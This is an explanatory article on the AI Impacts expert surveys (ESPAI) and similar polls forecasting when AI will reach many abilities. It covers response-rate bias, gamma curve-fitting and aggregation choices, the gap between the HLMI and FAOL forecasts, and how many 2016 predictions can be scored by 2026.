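# Surveys that forecast many AI abilities, and how far their predictions can yet be tested

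## Why surveys ask about many AI abilities at once

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) collect researchers' predictions about what machines will be able to do, and when. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run four rounds since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026), the group's summary of the latest round, calls the series the largest and longest-running of its kind. The respondents have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. They give dates or probabilities for machines outperforming humans at everything, and for several dozen much narrower abilities, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech or proving a publishable theorem.

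Nobody can score a forecast that machines will match people around 2050 until about 2050, but the people who want to use it (officials drafting rules, firms, students choosing a career) have to act long before then. Asking about narrower abilities helps with this problem.

Waiting a few years does not help much either. The most quoted result of the 2016 ESPAI survey is the respondents' combined forecast, which gave machines a 10% chance of beating humans at every task within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. By 2025, nine years later, no machine could do this. The forecast had given that outcome a 90% chance, while a sceptic who gave such machines a 1% chance of arriving by then would have given it 99%. The ratio between the two is 1.1 to 1, so the outcome is almost no evidence for either view over the other.

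### Early surveys of human-level AI

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) traces the practice of polling experts on when human-level AI will arrive to 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie questioned people attending a lecture series at University College London. Most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. They were right, but nobody could confirm that until 2022.

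Forty years later, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The groups included the hundred most-cited authors in AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and attendees of specialist conferences. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The conference attendees with a special interest in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full breadth of human ability, gave the earliest dates.

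Answers like these are good evidence of what the respondents believed, but most of the respondents' careers will end before anyone can check whether those beliefs were accurate. Comparing one poll with the next doesn't solve this problem, partly because experts can agree and all be wrong, and partly because the definition of human-level AI has not always been the same across polls.

### The four rounds of the ESPAI

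The 2016 round again asked when human-level AI would arrive, but it also asked when AI would gain each of 32 separate abilities. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, the two main conferences on machine learning, and 352 replied. Their combined forecasts put 20 of the 32 abilities within ten years, by 2026.

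In 2019 a different team, Zhang and colleagues, surveyed new researchers and some of the people who had answered in 2016 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Among the people they recontacted, the date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, though the panel was too small to distinguish this change from noise. Yet forecasts for several of the near-term abilities moved earlier. If the survey had asked only about high-level machine intelligence, its results would have looked like a mild loss of confidence. However, Zhang and colleagues had reworded many of the questions, including the definition of human-level AI, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats the 2022 round as the real rerun of 2016.

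*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023 the researchers recruited from six publication venues instead of two and found that authors from the four new venues held much the same opinions as the others. The fourth round went out in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

Every later score depends on how the survey defines its terms. A milestone is a task described in the survey, and respondents predict when it will become feasible. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in under a year if it chose to. AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to, so a milestone can become feasible without anyone building a system that does it.

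The milestones vary a good deal in precision. Charts of the results use short labels, such as "Fold laundry", "Good high school history essay" and "Beat humans at Go (after same # games)". The full questions are more specific: the laundry-folding machine has to match the speed and quality of a typical clothing-store employee, and the essay has to earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. The Go question came after machines had already beaten top players. It asks whether a machine could win after practising on only as many games as a human champion plays in a lifetime, so it is about how fast machines learn rather than how well they play.

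For human-level AI the survey has two definitions, and each respondent sees only one:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They concern what is possible rather than what employers adopt. The HLMI question also includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption.

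The table gives the median date for each, which is when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance, not the middle respondent's answer. The figures for 2016 to 2023 come from the survey team's own papers and pages. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, whose count of 1,580 respondents matches the one AI Impacts gives.

| Round | Fieldwork | People invited | Respondents | Tasks | Median date, HLMI | Median date, FAOL |
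|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 32 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | about 4,270 | 738 (17%) | 32 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 (15%) | 39 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 replied (10%), 1,580 analysed | – | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio gives no count of tasks for 2024, though AI Impacts keeps its questions nearly identical from round to round. For the 2022 HLMI date, Portfolio gives 2059 and Grace and colleagues give 2060, which looks like a rounding difference.

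On these numbers, the wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18 over eight years, with most of the drop between 2022 and 2023. The automation dates are much later and have varied more. In every round they fall more than half a century after the HLMI dates, although it seems that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know the cause, though the wording of the questions is one possibility. The surveys therefore give no single date for human-level AI, since the same population, in the same month, gave 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

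Forecast dates for individual tasks moved one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, with 21 of the 32 shared tasks moving earlier and 11 moving later. Relative to 2016, however, 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare had moved later, even though the forecast for HLMI moved 14 years earlier over the same period. Some of this is unavoidable, since a task that isn't achieved by its predicted date has to get a later one. It still suggests that respondents do not derive their HLMI date from their dates for individual tasks, which matters for anyone who hopes to judge the HLMI forecast by how the task forecasts turn out.

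### The argument for breadth

In 2017, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues noted that experts expected AI to reach many of the milestones in their survey within a decade, so events would eventually provide evidence about how reliable the experts were. This reasoning rests on four premises, any of which could turn out to be false.

1. *People can check predictions about near tasks while the answer is still useful.* For this the dates have to arrive within a few years, and observers have to agree on whether a lab could do the task. The definition of "feasible" makes agreement harder than it sounds. A public demonstration is enough to establish success, but the lack of one may only mean that no lab bothered.
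2. *Many checked predictions are better evidence than one.* How much better depends on whether the errors are independent. If one unforeseen advance, say in language models, makes translation, essay-writing and coding all arrive early, the forecasters have made one mistake that shows up in three places. The usual statistical correction divides the number of predictions, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between any two errors. With 32 predictions and a correlation of 0.3, that leaves the equivalent of about three independent ones.
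3. *A varied list shows where experts go wrong, as well as how often.* They might be good on games and poor on robots, for instance. To find that out one needs several tasks of each kind, and a grouping that nobody has adjusted after seeing the results. The 2023 list is thin in places: only four of its 39 tasks plainly call for a robot (assembling LEGO, folding laundry, running a city race and wiring a house).
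4. *Accuracy about near tasks is a reason to trust the same people about distant ones.* This needs the same knowledge to be at work in both cases. A researcher may do well on next year's results through having seen the drafts, and have no special insight into 2060.

Most of the interest in the surveys depends on using near-term forecasts to judge more distant ones, the step that a list of tasks supports least. The list is still useful to someone who rejects that step entirely, because software firms and labs have reason to care about the near-term dates whatever happens in mid-century. In 2023, respondents gave at least an even chance that AI could do all but six of the 39 tasks within ten years. The tasks given those odds included building an entire payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model (adapting an existing model with further training) without human help.

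Asking about many abilities also makes it hard to identify the individual researchers with good judgement. To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave each respondent only four tasks in 2023, chosen at random, which produced around 250 estimates per task. That is plenty for a group forecast, which the milestones can test, but four results per person, some of them decades off, are far too few to separate skill from luck.

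Grace and colleagues, who run the survey, argue that AI researchers are well placed to make educated guesses because they know the technology and how it has developed. They also note that these researchers are experts in AI, not forecasting, and may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical forces that affect progress. They warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth and present them as one source of evidence among others.

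Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replies to critics of the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025). Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates, but argues that they are still worth collecting. Policy always rests on guesses about the future, Grace argues, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. Grace adds that the answers disproved a common belief that nobody working in AI worries about catastrophe. The survey can correct that belief even if its forecasts are inaccurate, as long as respondents gave their real opinions. To be useful for policy, the forecasts need some accuracy, at least relative to the alternatives, and the checkable milestones could provide evidence for or against that.

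### Who answers, and who does not

Most of the public argument about the ESPAI has been over its sample. On its page for the 2023 round, AI Impacts reports sending 20,066 emails, of which 1,607 bounced. It received 2,778 replies, 15% of the working addresses. If the people who replied hold different opinions from those who didn't, the results don't represent the field as a whole.

Critics disagree about the direction of such a bias. Expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. This would make the forecast dates too early. Other critics suspect that worried people are over-represented. The survey became famous for its figures on human extinction, and Scientific American titled its report on the 2023 round *AI Survey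 Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024).

A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), AI Impacts' summary of the round, estimated that participants were paid $138,000 in total. The commenter suggested instead contacting a random sample of about 4,000 people and offering each more money, perhaps $100, so that a higher share would reply. This is generally sound practice, since a small sample with a high response rate can be more trustworthy than a large one with a low rate, but it would leave fewer answers for each of the 39 tasks.

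Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned how large the bias could be, and found it implausible that people with one opinion were three times as likely to reply as people with the other. Suppose 40% of respondents hold a view, and people who hold it were three times as likely to respond as those who don't. The true share among everyone invited would then be about 18%. An error that large would matter a great deal in an opinion poll, but it would take a large difference in response rates to produce it.

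In an October 2025 reply to complaints about the response rate, Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect only about 10%. A comparable recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, got 4%. There is also little sign that people left when they saw questions they disliked. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the final page, and the average question got an answer from 96% of those who saw it. Particular questions got few answers because AI Impacts showed them to only a random fraction of respondents, not because many people skipped them, as some critics had thought.

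The results could still be biased if people who never started the survey differ from those who did. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most recipients had no strong reason to expect questions about extinction. Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had thought about it little or very little, Grace found that the median probability given for extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

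This is a good answer to the charge that worried activists produced the extinction figure. It is less useful for judging the dates, because the check on people who had barely considered the subject covered only risk. The most relevant evidence on timing is a comparison by country of study. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than the rest. Correcting for this would therefore give a somewhat earlier date. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the population, which limits how far their low response rate could shift any result.

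Respondents need to resemble AI researchers as a whole if a survey is used to report what "AI researchers believe". This matters much less for scoring the forecasts, because volunteers' predictions about laundry-folding robots can be checked just as a random sample's can. However, the resulting score may not apply to a group with different members.

On that count the 2024 round looks weaker than the earlier ones. The response rate fell to 10%, and AI Impacts had to discard some replies because it had invited the respondents by mistake. Portfolio also reports that the survey team thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues AI Impacts draws its list from. Those researchers see unreleased systems before anyone else does, so they would know most about the tasks closest to becoming feasible.

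## From individual answers to one forecast

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date for HLMI from 1,714 sets of answers, and other reasonable methods give different dates. The same calculation produces the probabilities used to score the survey, so anyone scoring it has to choose a method first.

Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone, and answers questions about four tasks. AI Impacts randomly assigns half the respondents to fixed-probabilities questions, which ask in how many years a milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half get fixed-years questions, which ask how likely the milestone is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last period is 40 years because of a typing error in 2016, which the team kept to keep the rounds comparable.

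In 2023, Grace and colleagues dropped 555 answers in which the probability fell in later years, which is impossible for the chance that something has happened *by* a given year. They also dropped 117 answers in which the three probabilities added up to 100%. These came from people who had made the first mistake elsewhere and had presumably divided 100% among three periods. Including incomplete and non-numeric answers, they removed about 8% of the total. They recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years and found that the exact figure made no difference to their results.

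### Fitting a curve to three answers

Three points leave out the years in between and make it hard to compare rounds, since "within ten years" meant 2026 in the first round and 2033 in the third. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, adds that the two halves of the sample can only be combined through full curves, because one half gave dates and the other probabilities.

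AI Impacts therefore fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. The gamma is a standard family of curves for waiting times, in which the chance of the event arriving at time *t* is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/θ). Its two adjustable numbers are the scale, θ, which stretches or shrinks every date by the same factor, and the shape, *k*, which sets how far apart the dates are relative to one another.

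A curve with only two parameters, *k* and θ, cannot always fit three points. Imagine a respondent who gives a task a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 50. This is a sensible opinion if AI will probably manage the task soon but there could be a long wait if the obvious approach fails. The 50% date is twice the 10% date, and the 90% date is five times the 50% date. Changing θ multiplies all the dates by the same factor, so these ratios depend only on *k*. If the 50% date is kept at 10 years, a *k* of about 4.5 gets the first ratio right but puts the 90% date at 17.6 years instead of 50. A *k* of about 0.6 gets the second ratio right but puts the 10% date at roughly six months instead of five years.

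The fitted curve has to miss somewhere, and the loss function, which measures how bad a miss is, determines where. AI Impacts minimises the sum of squared errors, Σ(*p* − *q*)², where *p* is the respondent's probability and *q* the curve's. For the invented respondent, the best curve by this measure runs through the first two points and misses the third. It gives a probability above 99.999% at 50 years, where the respondent said 90%. The squared error there is only about 0.01, and moving the curve closer to the third point would add more squared error at the first two than it removed. But the curve reduces the respondent's one-in-ten chance of a wait longer than 50 years to less than one in 100,000.

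Adamczewski found the same thing in the real answers. One person gave a 90% chance by 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by several hundred. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor in this way, and they always missed the 10% or the 90% point. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead, −Σ[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)], which grows very large when a curve assigns near certainty to something the respondent doubted. For the invented respondent, log loss gives a compromise of roughly 20%, 38% and 93% at the three dates. Adamczewski's own solution drops the gamma distribution and uses flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly.

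Changing the loss function or the type of curve has little effect on the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable, though Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding why the effect is so small. The choice would matter more to someone grading individual respondents, because the gamma curve can remove a respondent's doubts.

### Averaging the curves

To combine the curves, AI Impacts takes each year in turn and averages everybody's probability for it. The median date comes from this average.

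Averaging the dates instead would give a useless forecast. In 2023, the mean answer for when FAOL would reach a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years. Answers of "never" from fewer than 1% of respondents are enough to produce a mean that large.

A subtler weakness of averaging probabilities is that the result can hardly change when one forecaster becomes much more sceptical. Adamczewski gives an example with two forecasters. If one gives an event a 1% chance and the other 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5%. If the first instead says 0.1%, a tenth of the original figure, the mean falls only to 5.05%.

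A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 1% and 10% become 1/99 and 1/9. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives 0.0335, which converts back to a probability of 3.2%. For 0.1% and 10%, the odds are 1/999 and 1/9, the square root of their product is 0.0105, and the probability is 1.0%. Lowering one answer from 1% to 0.1% therefore cuts the combined forecast by about two-thirds. Whether that makes the forecast better or worse depends on whether the person who wrote 0.1% had good grounds for such confidence or was careless with small numbers.

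In any case, this method doesn't work on the ESPAI data. In almost any year, many of the individual curves are indistinguishable from 0 or 1, and just one of these is enough to make the geometric mean 0 or 1 as well. Capping the extreme values avoids this, but then the result depends heavily on where the cap is set. Adamczewski found that the arithmetic mean behaves roughly as if every forecast had been capped at 10% and 90%, which is odd for a survey that asks half its respondents for the dates by which they see a 10% and a 90% chance.

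This leaves the median, the middle respondent's probability in each year. For HLMI, FAOL and the four jobs in the survey (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), the median is below the mean in the early years and above it later. In the early years, most people give a probability near zero while a minority gives a high one, which raises the mean. If the tasks follow the same pattern, the choice between mean and median matters most for the early dates, which are the first that anyone can check.

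For FAOL around 2080 to 2100, respondents' probabilities cluster near 0 and near 1. The mean falls between the clusters, at a probability very few respondents hold. The median isn't obviously better, since it can jump from one cluster to the other when a few people change their minds. Adamczewski chose the median partly because it gives the same result whether one combines dates or probabilities, but reports "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

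The reanalysis also merges HLMI and FAOL into one forecast, weighting them equally. The table shows the years in which the 2023 forecasts reach a 20%, 50% and 80% chance.

| Forecast | Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

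All three rows are Adamczewski's calculations. The FAOL median comes out six years earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.

The case for merging is mostly about how people use the results. Adamczewski found that seven of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Readers who saw only the HLMI date, the earlier of the two, would think AI researchers expected full automation much sooner than their answers as a whole imply. On the other hand, nobody was asked the merged question, and the merged date of 2073 depends on the equal weighting. Adamczewski replies that the survey team already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree.

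I think the most useful part of the reanalysis is the spread.

 

The middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%, so a quarter of them thought it was 1% or less and another quarter thought it was 60% or more. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%. Grace and colleagues' charts include a narrow 95% confidence band, but it shows only how precisely the survey measures the average opinion. A larger sample would narrow the band even if respondents disagreed just as much.

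Grilo (2025) reposted these figures in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, and a reader objected that people who are 100% sure of automation by 2103 can hardly be experts. Grilo agreed that they were overconfident. But some of that certainty may come from the curves, because the survey has no question about 2103, and a curve that passes through 90% at 50 years will usually be close to 100% at 80.

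### Asking for a date or asking for a probability

A consistent forecaster who expects a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years should also say 50% when asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years. The answers from the two halves of the sample are not consistent in this way. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, the fixed-probabilities half gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, while the fixed-years half gave it a 50% chance within 34. The published figure of 24 years comes from pooling the two.

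The gap is also there in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. These are the median responses from 2023, as Adamczewski lists them:

| Milestone | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 20 years | Chance in the longest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| FAOL | 40 | 70 | 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

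The effect appeared in 2016, and Grace (2022) reported that it persisted in the next round. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the pooled 37 years from 2022, so the effect does not fully explain the shift between 2022 and 2023.

The pattern is less consistent for individual tasks. In 2016, the median forecast was that a machine would have a 50% chance of composing a song good enough for the US Top 40 in ten years. When the question instead asked for the probability within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. AI Impacts' *Automation of music production* compares this with a similar task, faking a new song by a particular artist such as Taylor Swift. The median 50% date for that task was also ten years away, but the median probability within ten years was 60%, so the fixed-years wording gave the earlier forecast.

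Levermore (2023), who scored some of the 2016 predictions, used cases like this to dispute the claim that fixed-years questions consistently give later forecasts. Of ten sampled tasks, Levermore counted five with later forecasts under that wording, three with the same forecast and two with earlier ones. One of the five, transcribing speech, seems to be a mistake. The tables in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) list a 50% date of ten years and a 65% chance within ten years, so the fixed-years forecast is earlier. Correcting this would make the count four later, three the same and three earlier, and would strengthen Levermore's objection.

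In the same tables, fifteen tasks had a 50% date of exactly ten years, and the fixed-years answers were later for seven, the same for five and earlier for three. The 90% dates are much more lopsided. Fourteen tasks had a 90% date of exactly 10 or 20 years, and for 13 of them the other half of the sample gave a probability below 90% at that date, often far below. Phone banking, for instance, had a 90% date of ten years, but the other half gave it only a 40% chance within ten years.

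So Levermore is right about the 50% dates, where the effect is weak, but the effect is strong and consistent at the confident end. Some of the irregularity is probably noise. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that some tasks had only 24 respondents in 2016, which leaves about a dozen for each wording.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes that earlier forecasting research found the same difference between wordings but did not establish which works better, so the survey team averages the two. Averaging is fair when nobody knows which wording is more accurate, but if one is much better than the other, it makes the forecast worse than it needs to be.

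### Every task and every job

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger still. In the 2023 forecasts, FAOL comes 69 years after HLMI. Since machines that could do every task could also do every job, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, and its probability should be at least as high in every year. But in 2016, respondents' median probability of arrival within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL.

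On this reasoning, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people respond differently to two descriptions of the same thing. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the two groups of people. The forecast for HLMI is also too early to be consistent with other answers in the survey. In 2023, the combined forecasts put HLMI before the automation of surgeons and AI researchers, and even before the solution of a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which is a single task. Respondents may take "every task" to mean something vaguer and easier than a literal list of everything people do.

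Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the question sets that might explain some of the gap. One is that only the HLMI question rules out a major disruption to science, so the FAOL answers could include the risk of a war or a collapse in research. The FAOL forecast reaches 20% in 2051, by which time the HLMI forecast is above 50%. If disruption explained the whole gap, the chance of science escaping it until 2051 could be no more than 0.2/0.5, or 40%, so respondents would have to think a major disruption within 28 years more likely than not.

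The other difference is the order of the questions. Before reaching FAOL, respondents estimate when machines could take over four specific jobs, and then name a job they expect to be among the last automated. Many name work close to their own. In 2023, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. This is still an effect of presentation, but it might help if people who go straight to the HLMI question forget the hard cases.

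Respondents may also have read FAOL as a question about what employers will do. The instructions rule this out, but even a professional review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment, so a researcher hurrying through a survey could make the same mistake. Even so, seven decades would be a long time for employers to fail to adopt machines that are by definition better and cheaper than workers.

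Anyone who took the questions literally would give HLMI a later date than FAOL, which makes the gap harder to justify. The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire asks about HLMI "existing", whereas FAOL requires only that people *could* build the machines.

A third method somewhat supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues also asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the way to human-level performance it had come in that time. Projecting the same pace forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But reaching human level in one research area requires much less than doing every task, so this is weak evidence about which of the two dates is better.

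### What inconsistent answers show about accuracy

If HLMI and FAOL are effectively the same milestone, at least one of their 2023 median dates must be wrong by 34 years or more, whenever the milestone is reached. Grace and colleagues accept the point, and treat the wording effects as evidence that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide.

A large sample does not remove the effect of a question's wording. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, such as one researcher being too hopeful and another too gloomy, but a wording effect pushes everyone who sees that wording in the same direction, so it remains after averaging a thousand answers.

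One of the two HLMI figures could still turn out to be very accurate, because the inconsistency does not show which answer is wrong or in which direction. Consistent answers would not have shown that the forecasts were good either. A respondent who gave the year 2500 for every milestone, however AI Impacts worded the question, would be perfectly consistent. Each person saw only one of the two wordings, so no individual contradicted themselves, and some may have sound opinions that would stay the same under the other wording.

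The problem is also less serious for near-term tasks than for HLMI, at least for the 50% dates, but it still affects how to grade the forecasts. Depending on the wording of the question, the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a machine-made Top 40 song within ten years either a 50% chance or a less than 29% chance. Those ten years ended in mid-2026, so a grader can score both forecasts against the same outcome. Doing this across enough tasks would begin to show which kind of question gets better answers.

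## When a prediction falls due, and how many have

The Top 40 prediction has fallen due, meaning its date has passed, so a failure counts as well as a success. People also call predictions testable in looser senses, and the number of testable ESPAI predictions depends heavily on which sense they mean.

A prediction is most often said to fall due when its median date has passed. If a group is well calibrated, so that events happen as often as its probabilities imply, about half its tasks should become feasible by their median dates. A single miss is weak evidence, because the forecast gave it a 50% chance and a sceptic who expected no task to become feasible by then gave it nearly 100%. The miss favours the sceptic by only about two to one. Strong evidence can come only from the share of misses across many tasks.

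A stricter test is whether a task has been achieved by its 90% date. A miss favours the sceptic by about ten to one, so a handful of tasks can be informative, but 90% dates come much later and few have passed.

In the loosest sense, a prediction falls due when the event happens before its predicted date. That result is final, which is a reason to count it immediately, but anyone who counts only these cases will conclude that experts are too cautious, however good the experts are.

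### Why early successes mislead

Statisticians call the problem right-censoring, which means the outcome is unknown because observation stopped before the event. In medical trials, for example, some patients are still alive when the study ends, and the researchers know only that they survived at least that long.

Suppose experts give each of five tasks a median date ten years away, and the tasks become feasible after 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 years. The average is ten years, so the forecasts were very good overall.

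| Task | Feasible after | What an observer knows at year 8 | What an observer knows at year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 years | 6 years early | 6 years early |
| B | 7 years | 3 years early | 3 years early |
| C | 10 years | Not yet feasible | On time |
| D | 13 years | Not yet feasible | Late by at least 1 year |
| E | 16 years | Not yet feasible | Late by at least 1 year |

At year 8 the observer sees two early tasks and no late ones, with an average error of four and a half years. No task could have been late by then. At year 11 the observer knows which way every forecast missed, but not yet how late D and E will be.

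This happened with the 2022 survey. In his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared that survey's median dates with what AI had achieved, and counted nine tasks that came early and none that came late. No task could have been late yet, because the earliest median date on the list was 2024, for beating the best human players at Angry Birds.

Alexander's tally of six early and six late tasks for the 2016 survey has a milder form of the same problem. All six early tasks came from a group of fifteen with median dates in 2026, and in 2023 the other nine could not yet count as late.

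Early results can still test forecasts if the grader counts the tasks achieved before the date by which forecasters gave them a 10% chance. If the forecasters are well calibrated, this should happen to at most one task in ten, no matter how early the check is made. Alexander also found that it happened to eight of the nine early tasks from the 2022 round. By Alexander's dating, three of the nine had been achieved before the survey went out. That leaves at least five of the other 29 tasks achieved before their 10% date, when at most three would be expected. This suggests that the experts were too cautious, although Alexander credits ChatGPT with five of the new achievements, so they may have missed one event rather than five.

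A more general remedy is to calculate the forecast probability that each task would be feasible by today, then compare those probabilities with what has happened so far. Tasks that aren't yet feasible count too, in proportion to how likely they were to be feasible by now. Levermore (2023) did this for the 2016 survey. As of February 2023, four tasks had a forecast probability below 10%, 20 had one between 10% and 49%, seven had one between 50% and 89%, and one had reached 90%. All 32 could be scored, although only eight had passed their median dates.

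### Counting the 2016 round

The one-year limit in the definition of "feasible" makes failures hard to date, because a lab that started on the day a task became feasible might not finish for almost a year. Levermore therefore waits an extra year before counting a failure. In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, only predicted dates within the first five and a half years counted.

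A year is the minimum sensible allowance, because it assumes that some lab started at once. Successes need no allowance.

The next table sorts the tasks by median date, using the answers to the fixed-probabilities question.

| Median, years after survey | Date | Tasks | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | mid-2019 | World Series of Poker | 1 |
| 4 | mid-2020 | Angry Birds | 2 |
| 4.5 | end of 2020 | Grouping unseen objects | 3 |
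| 5 | mid-2021 | StarCraft; Atari after 20 minutes' play; sorting long lists; factoid questions | 7 |
| 5.5 | end of 2021 | Folding laundry | 8 |
| 6 | mid-2022 | Phone banking | 9 |
| 7 | mid-2023 | Translation; high school essay | 11 |
| 8 | mid-2024 | Recognising an object seen once | 12 |
| 8.5 | end of 2024 | Go with limited practice | 13 |
| 10 | mid-2026 | Fifteen tasks, including the Top 40 song, LEGO and the 5 km race | 28 |
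| 20 to 50 | 2036 to 2066 | Newly discovered language; bestseller; Putnam mathematics contest; publishable theorems | 32 |

In February 2023, Levermore's rule included the eight tasks with medians of up to 5.5 years. By December 2026, about ten and a half years after the survey, it includes the 13 tasks with medians of up to about 9.5 years. Without the allowance, the total is 28.

With the allowance, the 90% dates have passed for only three tasks: poker (5.5 years), Angry Birds (6 years) and grouping unseen objects (6.5 years). Without it, the total is nine, because another six tasks had a 90% date of exactly ten years.

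| 2016 predictions that had fallen due | February 2023, with allowance | February 2023, without | December 2026, with allowance | December 2026, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median dates | 8 | 9 | 13 | 28 |
| 90% dates | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The gap between 13 and 28 comes entirely from the fifteen tasks with a median of exactly ten years. The final questionnaire file in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* is dated 17 May 2016, so these predictions fell due around the middle of 2026 and their extra year runs until mid-2027. If a lab demonstrates one of the tasks before then, that will be good evidence that it was feasible in mid-2026, and the prediction will count as correct. Marking every undemonstrated task as a failure today would be slightly unfair to the experts.

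The cluster at ten years probably reflects a preference for round numbers more than any particular belief about 2026. Only about a dozen people answered each version of some questions, so a median of ten could easily have been eight or thirteen with different respondents.

The extra predictions may also add less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.3, the correction described earlier makes eight predictions equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, 13 to 2.8 and 28 to 3.1. Going from eight to 28 therefore adds only about half an independent prediction. With a correlation of 0.1, the figures are 4.7, 5.9 and 7.6, and the same 20 results add about three.

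### Comparing the two kinds of question

Levermore left out the fixed-years answers in 2023 because none of their dates had arrived. All 32 ten-year answers fell due in mid-2026. They avoid the censoring problem because each is a probability that a task would be feasible by that date, and every task either was or was not feasible by then.

There are three different totals for how many of the 32 tasks the experts "expected" within ten years. Grace (2017) reported that the median respondent considered either 16 or 28 of them more likely than not, depending on the question. In the combined forecast in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the total was 20. "More likely than not" is slightly too strong, because many of the answers were exactly 50%. If only answers above 50% are counted, the total is seven under the fixed-years question and 13 under the fixed-probabilities question.

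Adding up the probabilities gives a better comparison, because the result doesn't depend on which side of 50% an answer falls. In AI Impacts' tables, the ten-year probabilities sum to 12.9, so the fixed-years half of respondents expected about 13 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by mid-2026. The fixed-probabilities answers imply at least 17.9 tasks, counting each task at the highest of the three stated probabilities it had reached by year ten.

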